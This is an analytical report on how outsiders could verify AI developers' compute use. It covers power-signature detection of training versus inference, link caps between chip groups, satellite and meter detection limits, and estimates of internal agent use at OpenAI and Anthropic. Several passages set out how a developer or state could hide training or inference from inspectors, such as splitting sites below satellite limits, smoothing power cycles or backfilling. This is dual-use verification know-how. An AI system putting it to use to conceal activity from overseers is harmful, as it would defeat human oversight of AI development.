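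Researchers simulated inference whose power rose and fell by 50 per cent at 0.9 Hz to test how easily such a rhythm could mislead an inspector. All three of their methods for classifying power readings labelled it as training at least 97 per cent of the time. Because the researchers imposed the rhythm, the test doesn't show how often real inference behaves this way.

Bulk work is more likely than live customer serving to produce a regular power pattern, because nobody needs an immediate reply and the operator can send prompts in large batches. When Vercellino and colleagues ran fixed batches on one server, power rose quickly, then held steady or declined, and each batch took about 10 to 85 seconds. If a scheduler started a new batch on every server at once and waited for all of them to finish, the whole site's power draw would rise and fall together. With batches that long, the cycle would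 be much slower than is usual in training, but shorter batches could bring it closer.

A developer's own evaluations and generation of training text are work of this kind, so some internal use might be easier to notice than customer serving, though an inspector would probably mistake it for training. The developer can avoid this by letting each replica take new work as soon as it is free, which also keeps the accelerators busier. The rhythm of a synchronous training run is harder to break because its chips must wait for one another's results.

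## Inference can be spread over many sites

Separate inference replicas exchange almost no data, so a developer can keep them in one building or spread them across fifty. A synchronous training run is much harder to divide because its chips need very fast links.

### Links inside and outside a replica

A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so several chips share its weights. The 405 billion weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes (GB) at 16 bits each, more than a server with eight H100s can hold. For every token, each chip does part of the calculation and passes intermediate results to the others, so the links within a replica (one running copy of the model) have to be fast. A text model's replica regularly exchanges only prompts and answers with the outside world.

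*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses this model to calculate how much data enters and leaves a group of 128 H100s. During training, the group finishes a step every 6.2 seconds, then sends out a gradient for every weight and receives the average from all the groups. This requires about 131 GB per second in each direction. For inference, the paper assumes that the group reads prompts at 40,000 tokens per second and that each token takes 17 bits, enough to pick one entry from a vocabulary of 128,000. That comes to 85 KB per second, about 1.5 million times less than training.

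The inference figure is rough because it is scaled up from a test on 16 chips, and a larger group may process more tokens per chip. But even if the figure were a hundred times too low, training would need about 15,000 times as much data as inference.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that a leading model needs around ten chips for inference and runs more efficiently on perhaps 128. At the example fleet's 1.1 kW per accelerator, a 128-chip replica draws about 140 kW. NVIDIA's rack-sized GB200 server holds 72 accelerators, so two racks are enough for one such replica. Even a 512-chip replica needs less than 0.6 MW. The example developer's 100 MW of internal inference could run about 710 replicas of 128 chips, and the developer could put any number of them wherever it had power. Each site would need a copy of the weights, which would have to be replaced only when the developer changed the model.

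Developers still have reasons to keep replicas together. One large site is easier to staff and guard than fifty small ones, and every extra copy of the weights is another that someone could steal. But a developer can choose to accept these drawbacks, whereas a conventional training run would be extremely slow without fast links.

### Capping the links between groups of chips

Scher and Thiergart propose using this difference to enforce a ban on large training runs. A data centre would wire its chips into groups of about 128, with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to everything else. Inspections and security cameras would confirm that nobody had changed the wiring, without requiring access to the developer's code, data or weights. Text inference could carry on, but a large training run would spend nearly all its time waiting for gradients.

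Scher and Thiergart suggest a cap of 125 KB (one megabit) per second, low enough to slow training even if methods improve. Groups might train alone for 100 steps before exchanging results and compress what they send by a factor of 100, which together would cut the traffic from 131 GB to about 13 megabytes (MB) per second. The cap would still slow this improved run about a hundredfold, while leaving room for 85 KB of text.

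A developer could also try giving each group different layers of the model, so that groups pass on intermediate results for each token instead of gradients. Scher and Thiergart calculate that such a run on 128 groups could process 12.5 tokens per second under the cap. Even if compression and other improvements raised that a hundredfold, the run would still be about 2,000 times slower than Llama's training.

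Under the cap, loading Llama's weights into a group would take about 75 days, so operators would need a switch that periodically restores the fast link, perhaps every 48 hours. Inspectors might also have to enclose each group in a metal cage to block hidden radio transmitters.

Scher and Thiergart describe their numbers as illustrative and raise several doubts about the cap. Low-communication training could improve by more than they allowed for. Developers might come to spend most of their training budget on generating text for models to learn from, which the cap wouldn't slow because it is inference. The cap could block legitimate services that produce images or video, and a country that abandoned the agreement could easily restore the fast links. They still think it unlikely that better training methods will completely close the gap between gradients and tokens.

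The cap would not limit internal use, since a group of chips that can serve customers can also run the developer's own agents. Scher and Thiergart mention a stricter version, with groups of only four chips, that would make the largest models very slow to run, but for customers as well as staff.

### How small a site satellites can find

A developer that wanted to hide its inference would have to divide it among sites too small for outsiders to notice. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit for detection by satellite at about 10 MW, or the computing capacity of 10,000 H100s. They rely mainly on a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025, which judges from satellite images whether a building is a data centre. It found every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that size. The largest of the four was 3.2 MW, so the sample can't show how well the classifier works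 between 3.2 and 10 MW.

The limit exists because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and larger sites need more distinctive equipment to remove it.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or the ground | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices |
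| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor units beside a 12-metre container | Ordinary shops and offices |

A 10 MW data centre fits into about 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite US survey data in which 43 per cent of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A row of towers next to a small building is therefore unusual. A 1 MW site uses the same chillers as a supermarket, so its cooling equipment gives an analyst much less evidence.

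Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10 MW figure rests on a single analysis. It shows that sites of that size can be detected, but a more thorough search might find smaller ones, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public knows about. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures, but only of the same exterior, and a hostile state can keep them out of its airspace. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise from cooling machinery have to be close to the building, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a whole country.

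Some larger sites could also escape notice. Koopmanschap and Barten say that outsiders can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. Some big sites lack the usual signs even when no one is trying to hide them. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how this research organisation catalogues AI data centres, notes that Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. Such a building probably uses more than 10 MW. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space.

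A 10 MW site can run about 70 replicas of 128 chips each, so inference still works at sites far below the satellite limit. The example developer could split its 100 MW of internal inference across 20 sites of 5 MW each, and satellite images might miss all of them. The developer would still have to obtain about 91,000 accelerators, which could show up in sales records.

### Known sites with unknown uses

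Most developers do not need to do that, because they can run internal inference at sites that are already publicly known. Epoch AI's catalogue shows how much outsiders can learn about a site without learning what it is used for.

Epoch AI finds candidate sites through company announcements, news reports, other databases and satellite images. It then looks for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Local permits often add the address, the owner and the size of the generators. Epoch AI uses the number and size of the cooling fans to estimate how much power the computers can use, then estimates computing capacity from the chips that the owner probably had at the time.

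These estimates can be very accurate. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each for one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit. It expects about 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Epoch AI's catalogue now covers 99 sites with a combined computing load of 15.7 gigawatts. The largest is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,246 megawatts. As of 6 November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the catalogue covered 45 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 78 per cent. At launch, it covered 13 large US sites with about 15 per cent of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

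The missing 55 per cent isn't necessarily secret, because the catalogue mostly covers the United States and leaves out most sites that opened before 2024. Epoch AI is also more likely to miss sites below 100 MW, and it acknowledges that many such sites could add up to a significant amount of computing.

Satellite images are useful for checking companies' claims about construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues that permits and company publications aren't enough by themselves, and that imagery could help verify future AI agreements. Imagery could work well for an agreement that limited the number or size of data centres.

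Images are much less useful for checking a limit on internal use. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* entry gives the site's location, owner, estimated computing load (237 MW), estimated capacity (about 199,000 H100-equivalents) and likely chip types. It lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative. Epoch AI says that AI companies' deals to rent computing from firms such as Oracle and Amazon often leave outsiders unsure who uses a site and how much of it they use. Even when a site has one known user, that company may use it to train models, run experiments and serve customers.

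Capacity estimates also don't show how busy the machines are. According to Epoch AI, data centres like those in its catalogue typically use 60 to 80 per cent of their power capacity on average. Across the catalogue's 20.4 GW of total capacity, including cooling, the difference between 60 and 80 per cent is about 4 GW, which is forty times the power the example developer uses for internal inference.

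Hiding sites would matter more under a rule that restricted all use of a particular model. Scher and Thiergart point out that monitoring all of a model's inference requires knowing about every running copy. They suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and monitoring that data centre closely. This would replace searching for sites with guarding a known one, but it would need the developer's cooperation.

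### Ord's argument about concentrated data centres

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that developers would have less need for enormous data centres if they put most of their additional computing into inference instead of larger training runs, because inference is much easier to spread across many locations. They could avoid needing a huge supply of electricity in one place. Governments would lose some of the influence they have from approving large power plants, and they would learn less about frontier models by tracking the biggest data centres.

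Ord's argument depends on what the inference is used for. If people use it to get better answers from finished models, training runs could stay the same size while total computing grows. If developers use it to produce better training text, he thinks they could resume scaling up their large training runs, and they would then have the same reasons as before to build large sites.

Developers have continued to build very large sites since he wrote, as Colossus 2 shows. This doesn't refute his argument, which is about what inference requires rather than what companies find convenient. A company may build a huge site for training, or because a single large project is quicker to build, and then also run inference there. For now, much of the world's inference capacity may therefore be at sites that are easy to find by satellite.

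### Training across several sites

Training is also becoming easier to divide. DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, gives each of several groups of chips its own copy of the model and share of the data. Each group trains separately for many steps, then the groups combine their changes to the weights and continue from the result. If they do this every 100 steps, they exchange data a hundred times less often than in conventional training. In the original version, though, every group had to wait for the slowest one.

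*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that removes most of this waiting. Each group keeps training while a central program, running on ordinary processors, collects its changes one small part of the model at a time. The program can continue without a group that is slow or has failed, and it gives more weight to groups that have processed more data.

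*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional training. Models trained in the two ways had almost the same average test score, 64.1 and 64.4 per cent.

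These results come from the method's developers, and the paper's main comparisons stop at models with 9 billion parameters, while Llama 3.1 has 405 billion. Douillard, Rush and colleagues say that the method compares better with conventional training as models grow, but they haven't shown this for a frontier model. The method also still needs a link of 0.84 gigabits per second, which is more than 800 times the cap that Scher and Thiergart suggest, although the comparison is rough because the groups and models differ in size.

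Splitting a training run across sites makes it less conspicuous, but the chips within each group still work in step. Suppose the example developer splits its 100 MW training run evenly across its ten sites and uses the remaining 90 MW at each for inference. With the 30 per cent power drop assumed earlier, the training load at each site would fall by about 2.3 MW in every cycle, instead of 23 MW at a single site, giving an RMS swing of about 1.1 MW. If the inference ran in 64-chip replicas whose power varied independently by 40 per cent, it would add about 1 MW of irregular variation. An inspector with a fast meter would find the training harder to detect than at a single site, but most of its swing would still be near one frequency. Internal inference split in the same way would only add a little more irregular variation.

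An outsider with only satellite images could miss a divided training run. Scher and Thiergart expect large runs to stay in a few big data centres as long as they are legal, but they think a state breaking a ban would probably spread its training over many smaller groups, for example of around 5,000 chips each. At 1.1 kW per chip, such a group would draw 5.5 MW, below the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable.

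Low-communication training could also use capacity that customers leave free. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated this with a 2-billion-parameter model, starting with four groups of chips and adding as many as 12 more when spare machines became available, as they might at night. Training finished in 62 per cent of the usual time with the same total computing and similar test scores. A developer that did this at large scale would have a steadier load through the day and night, as it would if it gave the spare machines to its own agents.

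## Internal use runs on the same machines as customer serving

A developer can immediately give spare machines to its own agents because a server that has just answered a customer already holds the weights and software needed for internal use.

### One queue for staff and customers

A request to a model carries a prompt, some settings and a credential that identifies the account. Software checks the credential, counts the tokens towards the account's bill or limit, and passes the prompt and settings to a replica of the model with room for the request. The replica needs nothing else, so its accelerators do the same arithmetic whether an employee or a customer sent the request. The account name stays in the developer's logs.

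Developers can save money by batching staff requests with customer requests. During decode, a chip loads the weights once per step for the whole batch, so one more request adds little to the cost of a step. A separate replica for staff would load the same weights for fewer requests. If 2 per cent of requests came from inside the company and each batch held 64 requests picked at random, about 73 per cent of batches would include at least one internal request (1 − 0.98^64). Even a perfect power probe on a single chip would then mostly measure batches that mix internal and customer requests.

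Internal use can be hard to distinguish from customer use, as one OpenAI engineer's bill shows. According to daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens*, Steinberger ran 100 copies of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for 30 days to work on OpenClaw, an open-source project. The agents made 7.6 million requests through OpenAI's API, the interface that customers' software uses, and OpenAI covered the cost as a research investment. When Steinberger joined OpenAI, he said that OpenClaw would move to an independent foundation, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*. Someone could reasonably count this work as internal use, because an employee ran it at the company's expense, or as work for an outside project.

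Even someone who could read a request couldn't always tell from its subject whether it was internal. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, an article about a study of employment at Anthropic, describes a sales representative there who used AI to build a dashboard and sales pipeline in three to four hours. Sales teams at Anthropic's customers could be asking for much the same software. Non-technical staff at Anthropic went from two coding-agent sessions a month in August 2025 to 90 in May 2026.

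A developer may still keep separate replicas of a model for its staff, perhaps for security or so that a rush of customers doesn't slow down research. Internal use then has its own chips, but they are often in the same halls and behind the same power meters as the chips that serve customers. An outsider would need the developer's records to tell them apart.

### Models that no customer can use

An unreleased model can't share a batch with customers' requests, because each batch runs on a single set of weights. It needs its own replicas, which only the developer's staff and any outside testers use. The weight fingerprints that Shavit suggested would therefore reveal internal use.

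An outsider can't tell from power readings which model a site is running. An unreleased model processes prompts and generates answers in the same two phases as the model before it. If it is larger, each replica takes up more chips and each token takes more energy, but an outsider measuring the site doesn't know how many tokens it produced. Higher power use could just as well come from more customers. Once the developer releases the model, the same replicas serve customers as well as internal users, and the computation doesn't change.

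Unreleased models may account for a good deal of internal use. OpenAI has published a chart of its median researcher's daily spending on agents, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced. Spending stayed between about $150 and $165 into July 2026, then climbed to roughly $600 by late August. Willison (2026) guesses that the climb began when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, and Astra accounted for all the extra spending, about three-quarters of the median researcher's use in late August was on a model that customers couldn't yet buy. The timing is suggestive, but spending kept rising after OpenAI tightened its restrictions on Astra on 7 August, which is some evidence against his guess. That share also depends on the price OpenAI assigned to a model that wasn't yet for sale.

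### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures agent use in the company's research organisation by running time and by price. By mid-August, agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. This is about 25 hours of agent time per person per working day, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each person. Before June, the agents' total was lower than the humans'.

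OpenAI also values the tokens at the API prices a customer would have paid. By this measure, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build its infrastructure or manage projects. The figures cover most of these people's use of coding agents and leave out the rest of the company.

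These amounts are far larger than what most outside developers use. In *State of AI coding spend*, which collects usage data from 800 developers, roughly half used $1,000 or more a month at API prices. The median OpenAI researcher uses that much in two working days. A company could probably identify its own researchers by how much their accounts use, but outsiders don't have that account data.

Use has also grown very quickly. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, measured at API prices, has recently been doubling about once a month. The estimate uses breakpoint fits, which let the growth rate change partway through the data, so it describes the latest stretch rather than the whole year. Growth was uneven over that year, and in the chart that Willison reproduced, the median hardly moved between June and early July. Free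 Press Journal reports that agent output for OpenAI's typical research employee rose 124-fold after December, which is nearly seven doublings in about eight months, so the rise in spending can't be due only to staff switching to more expensive models.

Anthropic counted about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The count leaves out Anthropic's other platforms and doesn't separate agents that were computing from those that were waiting.

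*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive agents' hours outnumbered employees' hours by six to one. Financial Express puts the ratio in the company's research organisations at 19 to one. But Claude, Anthropic's model, spends around 80 per cent of interactive session time waiting for a person to respond, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*. If the agents' hours include this waiting, and researchers keep their agents waiting as long as other staff do, the model works for only about four of the 19 agent hours for each employee hour. That would be close to OpenAI's 3.1, although the two companies may define running time differently.

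Both companies chose what to measure and supplied the data. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data, partly so they can monitor such figures. The public may still find the figures difficult to check. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had a high level of access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted details could help other AI developers move faster.

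### From agents to megawatts

Agent counts and dollars don't show how much electricity internal use takes, but they allow a rough estimate:

power = agents × tokens per second per agent ÷ tokens per second per accelerator × kilowatts per accelerator

The estimate starts from Anthropic's 30,000 agents, but the number of tokens each one uses is harder to estimate because agents mostly reread earlier text. At each step, an agent's software sends the model the whole history of the task, and the server reuses stored results for the parts it has already processed. In *State of AI coding spend*, these reused tokens made up 94.8 per cent of the total. About 5.2 per cent needed full processing, and most of those were new input. Text written by the agents made up 0.2 per cent.

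Steinberger's agents used 603 billion tokens, or about 79,000 per request, and each agent made a request every 34 seconds. If 5.2 per cent of the tokens needed full processing, each agent had about 4,100 tokens fully processed per request, or 120 per second.

Anthropic's agents seem to act less often. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitoring system analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August, which is about 373 per second, or one every 80 seconds for each of 30,000 agents. If each decision took one request the size of Steinberger's, each agent used about 50 fully processed tokens per second. The billion decisions may include some made by agents on other platforms, which would make the rate even lower.

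Scher and Thiergart's figure of 40,000 tokens per second for 128 H100s comes to about 310 per chip. That is the speed at which a 405-billion-parameter model processes prompts. Generating text is slower, stored results take time to load, and a frontier model may be larger. But newer chips are faster, and many models now use only some of their weights for each token. A range of 100 to 1,000 tokens per second per chip is a judgement rather than a measurement, and is wide enough to allow for these differences.

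The last number is Kimpson and colleagues' 1.1 kW per accelerator. Newer chips draw more power but also process more tokens, and the wide range for speed should cover the difference.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Fully processed tokens per second per agent | 50 | 80 | 120 |
| Tokens per second per accelerator | 1,000 | 310 | 100 |
| Accelerators needed | 1,500 | 7,700 | 36,000 |
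| Power at 1.1 kW each | 1.7 MW | 8.5 MW | 40 MW |

Prices offer a check on the high end. Steinberger's agents cost about $13,000 each for the month, and daily.dev puts the cost at roughly $3,000 each without Codex's more expensive fast mode. At $3,000 each, Anthropic's 30,000 agents would use $90 million of inference a month. Assuming an accelerator costs $3 an hour to own and run, that would pay for about 42,000 accelerators drawing 46 MW. The true figures should be lower because API prices must also cover the seller's other costs and any profit.

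At fast-mode prices, the same calculation gives about 200 MW. gentic.news reports that a safety research project by Claude agents took 800 compute-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, compared with $18 an hour for Steinberger's agents in fast mode. The $18,000 may include the cost of experiments as well as the agents' tokens, but if agents doing serious research routinely cost this much to run, the table's high estimate is too low.

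A reasonable working estimate is 20 MW, or 2 per cent of the example fleet. This is more than twice the middle estimate, which leaves some room for agents on other platforms and for the models that check what the agents do. Anthropic's monitor screens every agent action before it takes effect, so each action requires some further inference. The true figure could easily be several times higher or lower. The estimate also excludes other internal uses, namely large tests of new models and the generation of training text. Including them could bring the total close to the 100 MW in the earlier examples.

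### What a stop would look like

Suppose the example developer promises to stop all its internal agents, which draw 20 MW spread evenly over ten 100 MW sites. Power draw at each site would fall by at most 2 MW.

The real drop would probably be smaller. A busy server's power draw levels off well before the server reaches its capacity for requests, so removing 2 per cent of the requests from every batch might hardly change the power draw. If the developer instead emptied 2 per cent of its replicas and left them on, the site's load would fall by about 1.5 MW, because idle accelerators still draw nearly a quarter of the training level in Latif and colleagues' measurements.

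In the earlier example, customer demand moves each site's load by 50 MW a day, and by about 15 MW in 15 minutes if it changes as fast as in Wilkins and colleagues' simulated hall. A lasting drop of 2 MW could come from a quiet week, a public holiday or slightly more efficient serving software. Adding up the ten sites' loads wouldn't help much, because customer demand tends to rise and fall at all of them together.

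An abrupt stop would be easier to see. If the developer switched off every agent at noon on a date the inspector knew in advance, good meters at all ten sites might show a small drop at the same moment. The developer could avoid this by winding the agents down over a few hours, which it might have to do anyway so they could finish their work safely.

All this assumes that the developer leaves the freed capacity unused. The developer is more likely to give the accelerators other work immediately, which is called backfilling. That work could be customers' bulk jobs or research experiments. Research experiments used most of OpenAI's computing in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. If the new work draws as much power as the agents did, the site's load doesn't change.

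On 7 August 2026, OpenAI required staff to run Astra only in more secure research environments, after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. According to figures OpenAI published, the number of GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in the following week. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the loss. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had held about a quarter of the GPUs in this group of jobs, and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent. OpenAI expects future restrictions to have the same effect, because freed compute "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses".

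The case is only indirect evidence about agents, because it involved training jobs and its figures were for assigned GPUs, not electricity. Backfilling also took longer after an earlier restriction on 20 July, when OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service that its training relied on. Reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. A stop that disables shared tools can therefore leave a temporary gap. Stopping staff requests to a model that customers also use should leave a much shorter gap, because the same replicas can take customers' requests in the next step.

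A developer that has stopped its agents still has good reason to backfill its expensive chips with other work, so steady power use isn't a sign of cheating. A drop in power use doesn't prove compliance either, because the developer could cut each site's load by 2 MW by postponing some customers' bulk jobs while its agents kept running as before.

Stopping a training run, by contrast, changes how a site's power draw fluctuates. Suppose a 100 MW run at one site stops, and the developer immediately fills the site with inference. The average load stays at 100 MW, but the load no longer falls by 23 MW about once a second, and the RMS swing drops from about 11 MW to about 1 MW. An inspector with a fast enough meter could see that the run had stopped, unless the operator had already smoothed out the cycle.

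The test works less well if the developer replaces one training run with another. The cycle comes back, perhaps at a slightly different rate, and the inspector can't tell which model the site is training. The test would still expose a breach of an order to stop all training, but it wouldn't show whether the developer had obeyed an order to stop training one particular model. OpenAI's restrictions in August were of that narrower kind.

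### If internal use keeps growing

The 2 per cent figure describes 2026 and could soon be out of date. In a November 2026 entry, Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If the example fleet's capacity grew 4.6-fold a year and internal use doubled every month, it would rise from 2 per cent of the fleet to about 11 per cent in three months and fill the whole fleet in about seven.

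Growth that fast can't last long, because the developer would soon have to turn away customers, cut back on training or limit its own staff's use. Staff time may also limit growth. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Agents that need less supervision would ease this limit, though, and a developer that valued faster research above revenue might give them a large part of its fleet.

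Suppose internal use reached 300 MW, or 30 MW at each site. If the developer stopped it and left the chips idle, the drop would be easy to see, even in a monthly electricity bill. Finding other work for that many accelerators would also take longer than for 2 per cent of the fleet. If the developer replaced 85 per cent of the load, as OpenAI did with its GPUs in August, each site's load would fall by 4.5 MW, which is small compared with the daily cycle.

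An outsider would learn even less while the agents kept running. Internal use could grow from 2 to 30 per cent of a site's load over a year, and the total load would stay the same if customer use shrank by the same amount.

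## What electricity meters can tell, from the utility bill to the chip

A site's total load shows very little about internal use, but it is the crudest measurement anyone takes. Readings taken closer to the chips are much more detailed, and some can be used to distinguish training from inference.

| Record | Who holds it | Usual detail | What it can help to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual survey | Government statistics agency | One total a year | Is there a large data centre here? |
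| Billing meter | Electricity utility | An average every 15 to 60 minutes | Is there a large site, and how busy is it? |
| Phasor unit | Grid company | 30 or 60 readings a second in North America | Possibly, is the site training? |
| Site meter | Inspector | At least two readings a second | Is the site training? |
| On-chip counters | Data-centre operator or cloud company | One reading a second | Is this chip training? |
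| Probe on a chip's power cable | Inspector | 200,000 to 10 million readings a second | Is this chip training, or doing undeclared work? |

None of these records contains the name of whoever sent a request.

### Bills and government surveys

A large customer's billing meter usually records average power over 15 minutes to an hour, because utilities charge for peak demand as well as total energy. The utility keeps the readings, so an authority with legal powers can obtain them without visiting the site. They are good evidence that a large site exists and of how busy it is.

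They can't show the one-second training cycle, because averaging almost erases it. If a load rises and falls *f* times a second and a meter averages it over *τ* seconds, the cycle shrinks in the readings by a factor of

|sin(π*fτ*) ÷ (π*fτ*)|

Averaging over 15 minutes leaves at most about one part in 2,800 of a power swing that repeats every second. The 23 MW swing at the example site would shrink to roughly 10 kW on a load of 100 MW. Readings 15 minutes apart are also too infrequent to track the alternation between rollouts and updates in synchronous reinforcement learning, which took about 23 minutes in the earlier example. One-minute readings could track it.

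Government statisticians have had much less to work with than utilities. Tristan Abbey, head of the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), said in March 2026 that data centres were a part of the economy "that we don't have a lot of visibility into", according to Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use*. The EIA started with pilot surveys in Virginia, Texas and Washington State, and told Senator Elizabeth Warren in an April letter that responses were voluntary (EIA, 2026). In the same letter, it announced plans for a mandatory survey, the first of its kind, according to *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026), from Warren's office.

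The agency's proposal, published on 27 November, would have data centres of 1 MW or more report their energy use every year. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) puts the number of filers at 1,400. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), adds that the survey would begin in 2027, count cooling and backup-power equipment, and cover campuses whose buildings share power and cooling. The agency is taking comments until 26 January 2027, so the terms may change. A lawsuit could also disrupt the survey. In 2024 the agency's survey of cryptocurrency mines stopped after two mining companies sued, calling it rushed and invasive.

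A 1 MW threshold would cover sites that satellite analysts miss. The developer in the earlier example, with 20 sites of 5 MW each, might escape satellite detection, but it would have to file a return for every site. If it wanted to hide them, it might not file. Utilities are harder to avoid. US regulators have approved a register to which utilities must report large customers, but 商傳媒 gives the register's threshold as 50 MW.

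The European Union mandated similar disclosures in 2024, according to devtake's *The US government is about to make data centers show their power*. The directive behind them, adopted in 2023, covers data centres with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment and makes the results public only in aggregate.

Annual totals would remove a large uncertainty about how much of its capacity a site uses. Epoch AI can estimate the capacity well but has to assume that the site uses 60 to 80 per cent of it. If a site with 100 MW of capacity reported 613 GWh for the year, an analyst would know it had averaged 70 MW. But the total would still combine every use of the site. The example developer's internal agents, at 20 MW, would use about 175 GWh a year, and the ten sites' returns would include all of this but not separate it from the electricity used to serve customers.

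### Fast grid records and on-site power

Grid companies also own much faster instruments. Phasor measurement units record voltage and current at points on the network, usually 30 or 60 times a second in North America and 25 or 50 in Europe. That is fast enough to record a training cycle. Each reading carries a satellite time stamp, so engineers can compare readings from distant places and trace an oscillation to its source. An authority could in principle search a grid company's archive for training cycles without entering the site or warning the developer.

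The unit records the data centre's load alone if it is on a line that feeds only that site. At a substation further away, it also records the load of towns and factories, and an analyst who found a cycle might not know which of two nearby data centres had caused it. The success rates in the detection studies discussed below don't apply to phasor records, because none of those studies used them.

Utility and grid records also leave out electricity that a site generates itself. If gas turbines at a 100 MW site supply 60 MW, the billing meter records only 40 MW. If the site has no grid connection, the utility has no readings. On-site turbines and batteries can also supply part of each fast swing in power, so a phasor unit records a smaller swing.

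The gas supplier meters the fuel that on-site generators burn. At 40 per cent efficiency, generating 60 MW of electricity requires 150 MW of gas, or 3,600 MWh a day. Generators of this size also usually need air-pollution permits. An authority could use the gas records and permits to reconstruct the site's total load, though not how it changes from second to second. The US pilot surveys may help a little, since Reuters reports that their first questions covered backup power supplies and their fuels. An inspector allowed on site can measure grid and generator power together by metering the cables that enter the computer halls, after the two supplies join.

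### Finding the training cycle with a site meter

A real training run's rate drifts, so a test for a cycle at one fixed frequency can miss it. Kimpson and colleagues solved this with Viterbi tracking, a method from passive sonar and gravitational-wave research for following a faint signal as its frequency changes.

Their detector takes five minutes of readings and cuts them into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. For each frame, it calculates how strongly the power varies at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, and divides each result by the median for the frame. The natural logarithm of that ratio is the frequency's contrast. The detector then looks for the best path through the frames, choosing one frequency in each. A path's score is

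*V* = (total contrast along the path − number of frequency steps) ÷ number of frames

where moving to the next frequency up or down counts as one step. Because each step lowers the score, a path can follow a slow drift but gains little by jumping to whichever frequency happens to be strongest. A training run scores highly because one path can stay on its cycle for the whole five minutes. Inference produces only scattered chance peaks. In one example it scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

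Kimpson and colleagues tested the detector on 200 simulated sites with a large training run and 200 without. With the threshold set for a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, the detector found every run whose rate typically drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96 per cent of runs at the largest drift tested, 1.5 Hz. A fixed-frequency test found 98 per cent of the runs that didn't drift, but only 23 per cent at a drift of 0.4 Hz.

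A fairly simple meter is enough, but it has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33 per cent. It fell to 32 per cent when each reading was a one-second average, because averaging over a complete cycle cancels out the variation. For a one-second cycle, the formula above gives zero with a one-second average and 0.64 with a half-second average. Meters that filter out fast changes before taking a reading would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the detector's full range of frequencies.

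An inspector who repeats the test every five minutes runs it 288 times a day. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, a site with no large training run would set off about three false alarms a day. The researchers therefore also combined the results into a running test that raises an alarm only when enough evidence has built up. Over a simulated day, this test wrongly flagged three of 2,000 sites.

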